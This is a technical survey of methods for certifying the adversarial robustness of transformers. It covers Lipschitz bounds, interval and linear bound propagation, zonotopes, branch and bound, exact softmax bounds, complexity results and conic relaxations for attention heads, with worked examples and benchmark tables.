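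If two inputs have different correct answers, no classifier can be correct on both and have certified radii at both that are greater than half the distance between them. Images of different objects are usually far apart compared with the radii above. But in text, replacing one word can reverse the correct answer, so a large certified radius around every prompt would force some answers to be wrong.

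The rescaling argument implies that the bound of 10 can't by itself explain the language model's fall to 21.2%. The limits on each layer are a more likely cause. Among other effects, they keep attention scores too small to single out a word.

### What a 1-Lipschitz transformer can represent

Some designs may lose accuracy because they can't represent the right functions, which no amount of training would fix. For example, Brau and colleagues note that a plain stack of ReLU layers with limited weight norms can't represent the absolute value function without shrinking its slope. Residual layers of a suitable form avoid this problem.

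*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, by Takashi Furuya, Davide Murari and Carola-Bibiane Schönlieb, extends the positive result to a kind of transformer. Its attention layer is

x − η · Σⱼ aⱼAyⱼ,

where x is the current token, the yⱼ are the context tokens, and the weights aⱼ are the softmax of the scores ⟨x, Ayⱼ⟩. The same matrix A appears in the scores and the values, which makes the layer a downhill step on a convex function of x. If η is at most 2 divided by the largest possible ‖Ay‖², the step never moves two values of x further apart.

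The theorem concerns functions that take a token and its context and return one number. Suppose such a function is 1-Lipschitz in the token and C-Lipschitz in the context, and the tokens lie in a closed, bounded region. Then for any ε > 0, some transformer of this kind satisfies the same two limits and differs from the function by at most ε everywhere. The proof shows that the maximum and minimum of two such networks are also networks of this kind, and that, at any two inputs, a network can take almost any pair of values the Lipschitz limits allow. The theorem then follows from a version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a classical result on approximation.

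So this architecture can keep its Lipschitz constants small and still approximate any function whose own constants are small. The theorem doesn't bound how large the network must be or show that training would find it. It also covers only a single output, while a language model outputs a score for every token in its vocabulary.

Even if training found the right network, it might be hard to certify. The theorem allows the linear maps at the start and end of the network to have norms above 1, as long as the whole network satisfies the Lipschitz limits, so multiplying the layers' bounds could give a number much larger than the true constant. The permitted step size η also depends on which tokens can reach each layer, which the paper describes as hard to estimate.

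The theorem treats the context as a distribution of tokens and measures a change by the average distance the tokens have to move, so moving one of 1,000 context tokens by a distance d counts as a change of at most d/1,000. If a function's answer depends on a single "not" in a long prompt, C must be in the thousands for moving that token by d to change the output by about d. The theorem covers such functions, because C can be any positive number, but a guarantee with so large a C would be weak against changes to many tokens at once.

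## Certifying a single input by bounding every operation

A Lipschitz bound for a whole model must hold for every possible input. A program given a specific input and perturbation set can compute a tighter bound, because it only has to bound each operation on the values that can reach it. The earlier layer x + ReLU(50(x − 0.2)) has a Lipschitz constant of 51, but if x starts at 0 and moves by at most 0.1, the ReLU outputs zero throughout, so the layer's output changes by exactly as much as x. The benefit is greater for dot-product attention, which has no finite global Lipschitz constant, but whose output can only change by a finite amount over any bounded set of inputs.

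Such a program can also bound a single number, such as the difference between the predicted answer's score and another answer's score, instead of the length of the whole output change. But the result applies to only one input, so each new input needs a new computation.

The general technique, bound propagation, carries a simple description of all the possible values through the network one operation at a time. Zhouxing Shi and colleagues extended it to transformers in 2020 using linear bounds, and Gregory Bonaert and colleagues used a kind of zonotope, a shape explained below, in 2021.

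### A small example

Let a number x vary between −1 and 1. Suppose one token's query is q = 2 + x and another token's key is k = 2 − x. Leaving out the division by √dₖ, their attention score is

s = qk = (2 + x)(2 − x) = 4 − x²,

which always lies between 3 and 4. Suppose the rest of a proof needs the score to stay below 5.5. The main methods give these ranges:

| Method | Proven range of the score |
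|---|---|
| Intervals | 1 to 9 |
| Linear bounds, fixed choice | 3 to 7 |
| Linear bounds, optimized | 3 to 5 |
| Zonotope | 3 to 5 |
| Linear bounds after one split | 3 to 4 |

All five ranges are valid, but the first two are too wide to complete the proof.

### Intervals

Interval arithmetic stores a lower and an upper limit for every number. Here q and k both lie between 1 and 3, so it bounds their product between 1 and 9. A product of 9 would need x to be 1 and −1 at the same time, but interval arithmetic doesn't track that q and k depend on the same x.

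A token's softmax weight is smallest when its own score is at its lower limit and all the other scores are at their upper limits. With three tokens and scores between −1 and 1, each weight lies between 0.063 and 0.787.

Interval arithmetic loses precision on normalization in the same way as on the product. If a perturbation only rescales a token by a factor between 0.9 and 1.1, layer normalization removes the change almost completely. Interval arithmetic bounds the numerator and the standard deviation separately, so its bounds allow each normalized number to vary by a factor between 0.82 (0.9/1.1) and 1.22 (1.1/0.9).

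Interval arithmetic takes about as much computation as running the model twice, but in deep models its bounds become too loose to be useful. In the earlier stack of 24 residual layers with F(x) = −x, it adds the range of x to the range of −x in every layer, which doubles the width each time. The final bound is no better than the one from the product rule, although the output is always zero.

### Linear bounds and back-substitution

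CROWN, a method from 2018, bounds each operation above and below by linear functions of its inputs. This gives a relaxation, an easier problem whose worst case is at least as bad as the true one.

In the example, q is at least 1 and k is at most 3, so (q − 1)(3 − k) can't be negative. Multiplying out gives

qk ≤ 3q + k − 3.

With q and k both at 3, the right-hand side is 9, which is no better than intervals. The improvement comes from back-substitution, which replaces q and k with their own formulas until only the input is left:

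3(2 + x) + (2 − x) − 3 = 5 + 2x ≤ 7.

Part of the dependence on x has cancelled. For the lower bound, (q − 1)(k − 1) ≥ 0 gives qk ≥ q + k − 1, and back-substitution reduces the right-hand side to exactly 3.

An MLP's ReLU can be bounded similarly. If its input z can lie anywhere between l < 0 and u > 0, the line u(z − l)/(u − l) bounds the ReLU from above, and αz bounds it from below for any α between 0 and 1. CROWN sets α to 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two lines. Its successor, α-CROWN, adjusts every α by gradient ascent to improve the final bound. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time and the certificate will still be sound.

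Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, describe how Shi and colleagues bounded softmax in steps, using linear functions to bound first the exponentials, then the reciprocal of their sum, and finally the product of the two. Each step adds error. The upper bound on an exponential is the chord between its endpoints, which gets much looser as the range of the score grows. At a score of zero, where the exponential is 1, the chord is at 1.54 if the score ranges from −1 to 1, and at 74 if it ranges from −5 to 5.

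Linear bounds can therefore fail abruptly as the radius grows. In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) ran CROWN on small attention models that tell handwritten zeros from ones. The average lower bound on the margin was 1.9 when each pixel could change by up to 0.02, −8.3 at 0.03, and −74.5 at 0.05.

Normalization would require linear bounds for a square root, a reciprocal and another product. Researchers often change the model instead. Liu and colleagues test transformers whose normalization leaves out the variance. This normalization is linear because it never divides by a number that the perturbation can change.

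### Choosing between two planes

The bound 3q + k − 3 is a plane above the curved surface qk, and it isn't the only choice. Since q is at most 3 and k is at least 1, (3 − q)(k − 1) ≥ 0 gives a second plane,

qk ≤ q + 3k − 3,

which becomes 5 − 2x after back-substitution. This also reaches 7, but at the opposite end of the range. The average of the two planes is 5 for every x, which is enough for the proof.

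Shi and colleagues always used the first plane. Liu and colleagues found a way to search over combinations using existing tools for ReLU. If U₁ and U₂ are the two upper planes, the tighter one at each point is

min(U₁, U₂) = U₁ − ReLU(U₁ − U₂).

A verifier can replace the ReLU with its linear lower bound α(U₁ − U₂), because it can't propagate this bent surface through the network efficiently. The result is (1 − α)U₁ + αU₂, a plane that is a valid upper bound for any α between 0 and 1. Setting α = 0 gives the plane that Shi and colleagues used, and α = 1/2 gives the average of U₁ and U₂. The same construction works for lower bounds.

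Liu and colleagues built two versions. The first sets each α to 0 or 1 by comparing areas, as for an ordinary ReLU. In the small example the areas are equal, so this rule would leave the upper bound at 7. The second adjusts all the α values together by gradient descent.

They tested both on models that judge whether a review is positive, using ten models and 140 tasks for each. The standard models had 1 to 6 layers, 8 heads and 512 numbers per token. TinyBERT, a compressed version of BERT, had 4 layers. Each task was to find the largest radius that the method could certify for changes to one word's vector, measured by the sum of their absolute values.

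With one layer, the new methods did about as well as the fixed plane. With six layers, the rule made the certified radius up to 1.8 times larger, and optimization made it up to 3.6 times larger. However, the rule sometimes did worse than the fixed plane. In a separate test on a three-layer model with a fixed radius, optimization raised the lower bound on the margin by an average of only 0.5%. A tighter softmax relaxation raised it by 1.2%, and the two together raised it by 1.6%.

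These are the average times for one of the two review datasets, on two GPUs:

| Model | Fixed plane | Rule | Optimized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 s | 0.09 s | 5.8 s |
| 3 layers | 1.05 s | 1.76 s | 102 s |
| 6 layers | 11.4 s | 12.6 s | 974 s |
| TinyBERT | 4.3 s | 5.3 s | 281 s |

With the fixed plane, certification took about 190 times as long for six layers as for one. The time grows quickly with depth because each new layer requires bounds on its inputs, and computing those bounds means going back through all the earlier layers.

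Longer sequences make the problem worse. With 1,024 tokens, each layer of GPT-2 small multiplies about 400 million pairs of query and key numbers. Giving each product one α for its upper bound and another for its lower bound would create about 800 million adjustable values per layer, over six times the model's total number of parameters.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope describes every value as a center plus a sum of shared error terms. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators* writes it as Aν + a, where a is the center, each entry of ν lies between −1 and 1, and A records how much each error term affects each value.

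In the example, one error term e stands for x, so q = 2 + e and k = 2 − e. Multiplying them gives

qk = 4 + 2e − 2e − e² = 4 − e².

The linear terms cancel because q and k share the same e. A zonotope allows only linear terms, so the simplest rule replaces e² with a new independent error between −1 and 1, which gives the range from 3 to 5. A better rule uses the fact that e² can't be negative, which gives the exact range from 3 to 4.

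Linear layers cause no loss at all. For other functions, *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which applies zonotopes to language models, uses a linear approximation and adds an interval for its error. Softmax benefits from being rewritten as

aᵢ = 1 / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ − sᵢ),

because any movement that all the scores share cancels in the differences. The exponentials and the reciprocal then add new error terms. Normalization adds more for its square root and division, although the shared terms still cancel part of a simple rescaling.

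Memory is the main obstacle. For a text of 1,024 tokens, each layer of GPT-2 small has about 6.3 million attention scores, and the exponential of each score adds at least one error term. After another layer of attention, these terms can affect most of the 786,432 numbers in the residual stream. A full table of their coefficients would take about 20 terabytes.

Verifiers can merge error terms to save memory, but *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that this reduces precision. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021) adds a separate store of independent errors, one for each value. Storing errors this way takes little memory but, as with intervals, loses track of how different values are related.

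### Branch and bound

If a bound is too loose, a verifier can use branch and bound, which divides the perturbation set into parts and bounds each separately. The verifier discards the parts it has proved safe and keeps dividing the others.

Splitting the example at x = 0 is enough. For x ≥ 0, q lies between 2 and 3 and k between 1 and 2. Then (q − 2)(2 − k) ≥ 0 gives

qk ≤ 2q + 2k − 4 = 4.

The other half gives the same limit, so one split recovers the true maximum.

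In ReLU networks, verifiers usually split on whether a neuron is on or off. Both cases are linear, so a finite number of splits is enough to decide whether the input is robust. Softmax and normalization remain nonlinear however finely their input ranges are split. Splitting the range of a score or a standard deviation tightens their bounds, but the verifier may have to keep splitting when the true margin is close to zero.

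The number of parts can double with every split, so 30 splits can produce a billion parts. A larger radius makes this worse because more operations need splitting. Some of this difficulty is unavoidable. Ataei proves that certifying even one attention head with two tokens is NP-hard when the query can vary.

### The exact worst case for a row of attention

At a softmax, a verifier often knows only an interval for each score and a coefficient cⱼ for each attention weight, which says how much attention to token j adds to the margin. It then needs the smallest value of

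Σⱼ cⱼaⱼ, with every score sⱼ between ℓⱼ and uⱼ.

Earlier methods relaxed softmax before accounting for the coefficients. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi solve the whole problem exactly with a procedure they call Vertex-Softmax.

Write yⱼ = exp(sⱼ), which lies between Lⱼ = exp(ℓⱼ) and Uⱼ = exp(uⱼ). The quantity to minimize becomes

R(y) = Σⱼ cⱼyⱼ / Σⱼ yⱼ.

Now hold every yⱼ fixed except one, yᵢ. If A is the sum of the other cⱼyⱼ and D is the sum of the other yⱼ, then R = (cᵢyᵢ + A)/(yᵢ + D), and its derivative is

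(cᵢD − A) / (yᵢ + D)².

The numerator doesn't contain yᵢ, so the derivative never changes sign as yᵢ moves. One end of the interval therefore gives a value at least as low as any point inside it. If we start from a minimum and move each yᵢ in turn to that end, we reach a minimum at a vertex, or corner, of the box of possible scores.

With K tokens, the box has 2ᴷ vertices, too many to check. Sorting the coefficients leaves only K + 1. To see why, let ρ be the minimum of R. For every y in the box,

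R(y) − ρ = Σⱼ (cⱼ − ρ)yⱼ / Σⱼ yⱼ ≥ 0,

with equality at the minimum. So the minimum of R also minimizes the numerator on the right, and there each token can be handled separately. If cⱼ is below ρ, yⱼ should be as large as possible. If cⱼ is above ρ, yⱼ should be as small as possible. If they are equal, yⱼ makes no difference.

The value of ρ isn't known in advance, but once the coefficients are sorted in increasing order, the first m tokens must have their highest scores and the rest their lowest, for some m from 0 to K. Each m gives one candidate, which running totals make quick to evaluate, so sorting takes most of the time, and that time is proportional to K log K. For 1,024 tokens, there are 1,025 candidates instead of about 10³⁰⁸.

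Take c = (0, 1, 2), with every score between −1 and 1. The unperturbed scores are all 0, so the weights are equal and the value is 1. The candidates are:

| Tokens with the highest score | Value |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| The first | 0.320 |
| The first two | 0.595 |
| All three | 1 |

The exact minimum is 0.320. Bounding each weight separately gives a minimum of 0.063 for each of the second and third tokens, so the lower bound on the total is 0.063 + 2 × 0.063, or about 0.190. Those weights would leave the first token with 0.873, but its maximum is 0.787. Requiring the weights to sum to one while staying within their separate limits raises the bound to 0.276, which is still below the exact minimum.

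Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also prove that no valid method can do better if it uses only the coefficients and the score intervals. The scores that produce the minimum are consistent with this information, so any such method has to allow for them.

The claim doesn't extend to methods that use information about how the scores move together. If the three scores in the example always rise and fall by the same amount, the weights never change and the true minimum is 1, but Vertex-Softmax would still return 0.320. Vertex-Softmax also treats the coefficients as fixed. When the perturbation changes the value vectors too, the verifier has to use a lower limit for each coefficient, which loosens the bound further.

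### What the exact softmax step gains

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi combined this step with score intervals from CROWN and called the result Vertex-CROWN. They tested it on small image classifiers with attention and a linear output layer, trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The 16-token models cut each image into patches of 7 × 7 pixels. The percentages below count only images that the model classifies correctly, averaged over two or three training runs:

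| Task | Change per pixel | CROWN | Vertex-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
| 0 or 1, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| 0 or 1, 16 tokens | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| 0 or 1, 49 tokens | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| Ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| Ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

So the softmax relaxation caused much of CROWN's failure on the two-digit task. With ten digits, certification requires ruling out nine incorrect digits instead of one, and most images remain uncertified.

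The gain is smaller in a full block with a residual connection and an MLP. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, taking the better of the two bounds raised certified accuracy from 5.6% to 14.0% for changes of up to 0.02 per pixel. The model's ordinary accuracy was 70.8%.

On selected small attention blocks, Vertex-CROWN took 0.03 to 0.07 seconds per problem, while α-CROWN took 1.5 to 3.7 seconds. In one setting with four tokens, Vertex-CROWN certified 62.5% of 24 problems, while α-CROWN and branch and bound each certified 50%. Branch and bound averaged 268 seconds there with a 600-second limit, so it would probably have certified more with more time. α-CROWN did better on a block with a residual connection at a change of 0.03, certifying 41.0% compared with 33.7% for Vertex-CROWN.

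In a full block the speed advantage disappears. The combined method took 1.13 seconds per image, compared with 0.11 for CROWN alone. The sorting step took only about 0.0002 seconds, and nearly all the rest went into computing the intervals and coefficients that step needs.

Longer sequences remain hard to certify. On randomly generated attention problems, 600 for each length, Vertex-Softmax certified 18.0% with 4 keys, 5.3% with 8, 0.7% with 16 and none with 32 or more. Looser bounds explain only part of the decline. The average margin left by the best attack also fell, from about 0.25 with 4 keys to 0.01 with 128, so on longer problems a much smaller error in the bound could prevent a proof.

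### The largest transformers that verifiers can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a report on the annual competition for verification tools, describes a benchmark with two vision transformers, which have two and three layers and between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. In each of the 200 problems, a tool has 100 seconds to prove that changing every pixel by up to 1/255 can't alter the model's answer. The designers replaced layer normalization with batch normalization, which is linear after training because its statistics are then fixed.

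α,β-CROWN, which combines optimized linear bounds with branch and bound and won the competition, proved 123 of the 200. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, proved 111. These figures don't give the share of all images that the tools can certify, because the designers had removed the images that plain linear bounds could easily verify and those that an attack could break.

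One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. Ladner and colleagues don't explain this result, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers, since it contains few if any problems with known counterexamples. Elsewhere in the competition, ten of ACT's results were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, so 123 is the safer figure for what current tools can prove.

Parameter count alone doesn't explain why these transformers are so small. In the same competition, α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems for VGG-16, an image network with 138 million parameters and no attention. Some of those problems allow only a single pixel to change, which keeps most of the network's ReLUs from switching.

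The six-layer models that Liu and colleagues certified have about 9.4 million weights outside the embedding table, many more than the competition's transformers. But the perturbations Liu and colleagues considered change only one word's vector, while the competition's change every pixel.

For GPT-2, the results cover only parts of the model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies individual attention queries in the first two layers of the 124-million-parameter version and in the second layer of the next larger version. A full version of its zonotope method would need about 590,000 error terms for each attention score, so the paper computes the bounds directly from the score's formula, which takes about a second per sample. It also finds that CROWN, which beats intervals on small models, does worse than intervals on GPT-2.

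## Why attention is hard to certify, and how close a certificate can come

When a verifier fails to prove robustness, either the model is fragile or the bound is loose. CROWN and zonotopes have no proven limit on how loose they can be on attention, so a failed proof doesn't distinguish the two cases. Ataei proves such a limit for a different method, applied to one attention head, and also proves that no efficient method can be accurate on every head. Researchers already knew similar limits for ReLU networks.

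### Exact verification of ReLU networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) states that, for ReLU networks, it is NP-complete to decide whether any input within given linear limits produces an output within given linear limits. This means that the problem is NP-hard, but a program can quickly check a proposed solution. A verifier works on this problem when it searches a box for an input at which another answer scores higher than the predicted one.

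Their proof encodes a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, which asks for true or false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU is enough to evaluate a clause:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃).

Each clause has the value 1 if at least one of its three parts is true and 0 otherwise. The network adds up these values, and the puzzle has a solution if the total can equal the number of clauses.

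Inputs are real numbers, so the proof also has to exclude values between 0 and 1. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) shows that the original proof doesn't do this correctly. For each input x, it computes ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) and accepts any result from 0 to ε, so x = 0.5 passes with a result of 0. If every input is 0.5, the three parts of each clause add up to 1.5, and the network marks every puzzle as solved, including those with no solution. Accepting only a result of exactly ε would fix this. The paper repairs the proof and shows that the problem is NP-hard even with one hidden layer and one output.

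As in branch and bound, once we fix which ReLUs are on, the remaining problem is linear and can be solved in polynomial time. But 300 ReLUs can have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Katz and colleagues' algorithm could ignore many of the ReLUs, so they were still able to prove several properties of 45 networks of that size, built for a drone collision-avoidance system.

The difficulty of certifying a transformer depends on which inputs the certificate must cover. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, ask whether any text of any length makes a transformer give a chosen output. If attention always goes to the highest-scoring tokens and the arithmetic is exact, no algorithm can answer this for every transformer. Limiting the text length or the number of bits per number makes the question decidable, but it remains at least NP-hard. A certificate for bounded perturbations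 covers a much narrower set of inputs, because it only considers perturbations of one given input.

### The limit of relaxing one neuron at a time

Relaxations avoid the exponential search. When a ReLU's input z can be positive or negative, CROWN bounds the ReLU's graph with one line above and one below. The tightest convex region containing the graph is a triangle, which keeps the upper line and requires the output to be at least 0 and at least z.

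Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, proved that a large family of methods, including CROWN and zonotopes, can't give a better bound than a linear program that uses the full triangle for every neuron. They then spent more than 22 CPU-years computing that best bound. Here are some of their results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The percentages are limits on robust error, the share of images that the network gets wrong or that some allowed change makes it get wrong:

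| Training | Change per pixel | Errors an attack found | Upper limit, exact solver | Upper limit, best triangle bound | Upper limit, faster method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.1% | 13.5% | 26.4% | 35.1% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 15.9% | 34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| To reduce certified error | 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

Given an hour per image, the exact solver finished every image only for the network trained to reduce certified error. For the other two networks, even the best triangle bound is far above the errors the attack found. On ten test images, for networks with ordinary or attack-based training, the attack needed perturbations 1.5 to 5 times as large as the certified radii. Training for certification removes most of this gap, so the barrier matters much less for networks trained that way.

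Handling several neurons together gives tighter bounds, but they can still be loose. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) gives an example of a layer that can output (2, 0) and (0, 2) but never (1, 1). Any convex region that contains the first two points also contains (1, 1), because it lies halfway between them. If the rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, the true minimum is 1, but a convex relaxation that handles each layer separately can't prove a lower bound above 0. The paper also shows that the gap between the true minimum and the provable bound can be arbitrarily large, and that splitting the input region or adding suitable neurons can remove it.

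### The worst case for one attention head

Ataei studies a head that reads normalized tokens z₁, …, zₙ, each of which may vary in its own box or ball. Token i supplies the query. With A = KᵀQ/√dₖ as before, softmax turns the scores sⱼ = zⱼᵀAzᵢ into weights aⱼ, and the quantity to bound is

φ = Σⱼ aⱼhⱼ.

Here hⱼ is the dot product of a chosen direction with token j's value vector, after the head's output matrix is applied. If the direction is the difference between two rows of the unembedding matrix, φ is the head's direct contribution to the difference between the two corresponding tokens' logits. The task is to find p*, the largest φ that the allowed tokens can produce.

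Softmax is easy to control by itself. Ataei proves that, for any number of tokens, the absolute changes in the attention weights add up to at most half the difference between the largest and smallest changes in the scores. If the scores can vary freely within a box and the values are fixed, Vertex-Softmax finds the exact worst case by sorting.

Some questions, such as which token gets the most attention, can be answered without softmax. That token is always the one with the highest score, so *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* certifies which it is by bounding the score differences sⱼ − sₖ. Both scores contain the same query, so part of the uncertainty about the query cancels.

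The hard part is working out which scores the tokens can produce, because when the query and a key both vary, their product couples every coordinate of one to many coordinates of the other.

### Two tokens are enough for NP-hardness

Ataei shows this with the maximum cut problem, which asks how to divide a graph's vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. The problem is NP-hard, and an attention head with two tokens can encode it.

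The key contains a number xᵥ between −1 and 1 for each vertex v. The query contains two numbers, yₑ and yₑ′, in the same range for each edge e. For a graph with m edges, the matrix A, based on a construction by Noga Alon and Assaf Naor, gives the key the score

s = (1/4m) · Σₑ (yₑ − yₑ′)(xᵥ − x_w),

where v and w are the ends of edge e. The score is linear in each number separately, so it reaches its maximum with every number at −1 or 1. The signs of the xᵥ then divide the vertices into two groups. An edge between the groups can contribute 4/(4m) = 1/m to the score, and an edge inside a group contributes nothing. The largest possible score is therefore the fraction of edges that the best division cuts.

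The query token also attends to itself, with a score of 0. If the key's value is fixed at 1 and the query token's at 0, the head's output is

φ = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ),

which increases with s. In a triangle, any division cuts at most two of the three edges, so p* = 1/(1 + e^(−2/3)), or about 0.661. If a division could cut all three, p* would be 0.731. A program that could decide, for every such head, whether p* reaches a given threshold would therefore solve maximum cut.

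The hardness comes entirely from the query-key product, because softmax here only turns one score into an output that increases with it. The head always has two tokens, but their width grows with the graph, so the result applies to wide tokens, not long texts.

Even a good approximation is hard to compute in general. Johan Håstad proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always approximate the maximum cut within a ratio better than 16/17. Ataei uses this result to derive a limit for heads with two tokens in boxes, a varying query and fixed values, whose key score can move over an interval of length 1.12 to 2. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can certify every such head to within 1/200 of the output's range. A score change of this size is moderate, since it multiplies the ratio between two attention weights by 3 to 7.

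As with ReLU networks, these theorems don't establish how hard it is to certify a particular trained head. They also depend on boxes, whose corners represent the two groups. For two tokens in balls centred at zero, with fixed values, the largest score is just the spectral norm of the matrix that pairs their varying coordinates, times the two radii. The complexity for balls with more keys or varying values is an open question.

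### Heads whose worst case is easy to find

If the query can't change, each token's score and value depend only on that token. The output φ is a ratio with a positive denominator, so it exceeds a number λ exactly when

Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) · (hⱼ − λ) > 0.

A program can maximize each term of this sum separately. The sum of these maxima, H(λ), falls steadily as λ rises, and p* is the value of λ at which H(λ) = 0.

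Suppose a head reads one fixed token, with exp(s) = 1 and value 0, and two words that each have two candidates:

| Token | exp(s) | Value h | exp(s) · (h − λ) at λ = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed token | 1 | 0 | −0.55 |
| Word 1, candidate A | 1 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Word 1, candidate B | 3 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Word 2, candidate A | 1 | 0.2 | −0.35 |
| Word 2, candidate B | 4 | 0.5 | −0.20 |

The largest terms are −0.55, 0.75 and −0.20, which add up to zero, so the worst case is exactly 0.55, with candidate B for both words. A text of 1,000 words with ten candidates each would have 10¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, but testing one value of λ would require computing only about 10,000 such terms.

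The same method works for continuous sets. If a token varies in a box, its possible pairs of score and value form a polygon, and if it varies in a ball, they form an ellipse. Finding the largest term is easy in both cases. On GPT-2 small, solving each case took a median of 0.13 seconds. The solution includes tokens that attain the maximum, so it gives both an exact certificate and the strongest possible attack.

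If every token, including the query, has a list of candidates, a program can solve the problem once for each candidate query and take the largest answer, so discrete choices don't make the problem hard. When the candidates are substitute words, this method applies directly only to heads in the first layer, where each token vector depends on one word and its position. In later layers, each vector mixes information from several words, so one substitution can change many vectors at once.

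### First-order and second-order certificates

When the query and keys both vary continuously, Ataei judges a certificate by how quickly its gap r − p* shrinks with the perturbation radius ρ. The head's output generally moves in proportion to ρ. A first-order certificate's gap also shrinks like ρ, so it can remain a fixed fraction of the output's movement however small the perturbation. A second-order certificate's gap shrinks like ρ², so this fraction goes to zero. Reducing ρ by a factor of 10 makes the first-order gap about 10 times smaller and the second-order gap about 100 times smaller.

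Ataei's first-order certificate uses a range for each score to compute a range for each attention weight. It then sets every value to its maximum and shifts as much attention to the tokens with the highest values as the ranges allow. This step takes 1.4 seconds for a million tokens. The gap is at most ΔR, where Δ is the width of the widest score range and R is half the spread of the possible values.

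This certificate can be loose because it can combine weights and values that no single input produces. In a version of Ataei's example, one key has score t/2 and value −2t, where t varies between −ρ and ρ, and the other has fixed score 0 and value −1. Raising the first key's value lowers its score, but the certificate pairs its highest value with its highest score. The certified upper bound therefore exceeds the true maximum by 17% of the output's range at ρ = 0.1, and still by 15% at ρ = 0.01.

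Vertex-Softmax can't avoid this error either. Ataei proves that no valid method can do better on this example if it uses only the ranges of the scores and values. A second-order certificate has to track how the scores and values change together.

### The conic relaxation

To do this, Ataei puts all the token perturbations and attention weights into one list ξ and introduces a new variable for every product of two entries. These variables form a matrix Y, which should equal ξξᵀ. Some entries of Y stand for query-key products, and others for an attention weight times the perturbation of its token. The scores and the output are both linear in the new variables.

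The condition Y = ξξᵀ isn't convex, so the relaxation replaces it with a weaker one. It requires that the matrix

X = [ 1 ξᵀ ; ξ Y ]

has no negative eigenvalues. Every real input satisfies this condition, so the maximum over all allowed X is at least p*. The relaxation is called conic because the matrices without negative eigenvalues form a cone, a set that stays the same when its members are scaled up or down.

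For softmax, let τ = log Σₗ exp(sₗ) and tⱼ = sⱼ − τ, so that the true attention weight is exp(tⱼ). The relaxation requires

exp(tⱼ) ≤ aⱼ ≤ ℓⱼ(tⱼ), with Σⱼ aⱼ = 1,

where ℓⱼ is the chord of the exponential over the range of tⱼ. The lower limit is convex, so the relaxation can include it exactly. The chord lies above the exponential by at most about w²/8 times the weight, where w is the width of the range. Since w is proportional to ρ for small perturbations, this error is of second order.

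A further constraint uses the known range of aⱼ to limit the variable that stands for aⱼ². Without this constraint, the gaps on small artificial heads shrank only slightly faster than ρ.

Ataei's main theorem bounds the gap by three terms:

r − p* ≤ K + ηR + ½ · Σⱼ (aⱼʰⁱ − aⱼˡᵒ) · νⱼ.

- K measures how much the chords can raise the output by giving extra attention to some tokens. Only tokens whose values can exceed the output, or come close to it, contribute.
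- The number η limits the product of the query's perturbation and a key's perturbation. For balls it is at most ‖A‖ρᵢρⱼ, using the largest ρⱼ of any key, and it is zero if the query is fixed.
- The sum multiplies the width of each attention weight's range by νⱼ, the distance that the token's value can move.

Each term contains a product of two small quantities, so the whole bound shrinks like ρ². A program can calculate the bound before solving the relaxation. Ataei also gives an example in which the gap is proportional to ρ², so a better proof could not improve the order.

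The number of tokens and their width don't appear directly in the bound, but both can affect it through the norms. GPT-2's normalized tokens have large norms, so even a small relative change can move the scores a lot. Once the scores can move by about 1, the chord error is no longer small. At that scale, the approximation result also rules out an efficient method that works for every head with tokens in boxes.

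### How tight the certificate is on GPT-2

Ataei tested all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on five plain sentences of 19 to 22 tokens. Every normalized token a head reads, including the query, could move within a ball whose radius was a fixed percentage of the token's length. Ataei chose the direction of the head's unperturbed output.

These are the median gaps at query position 4, where the head reads five tokens because the count starts at zero. Each gap is a percentage of the range over which the output can move:

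| Radius | First-order certificate | CROWN | α-CROWN | Conic certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20.5% | 8.3% | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| 0.2% | 21.3% | 18.6% | 15.9% | 1.9% |
| 0.5% | 23.3% | 63.6% | 52.7% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 26.9% | 217% | 172% | 9.8% |

The conic certificate was tighter than both versions of CROWN in every case. Interval arithmetic was far looser, with median gaps of 7 to 19 times the output's range.

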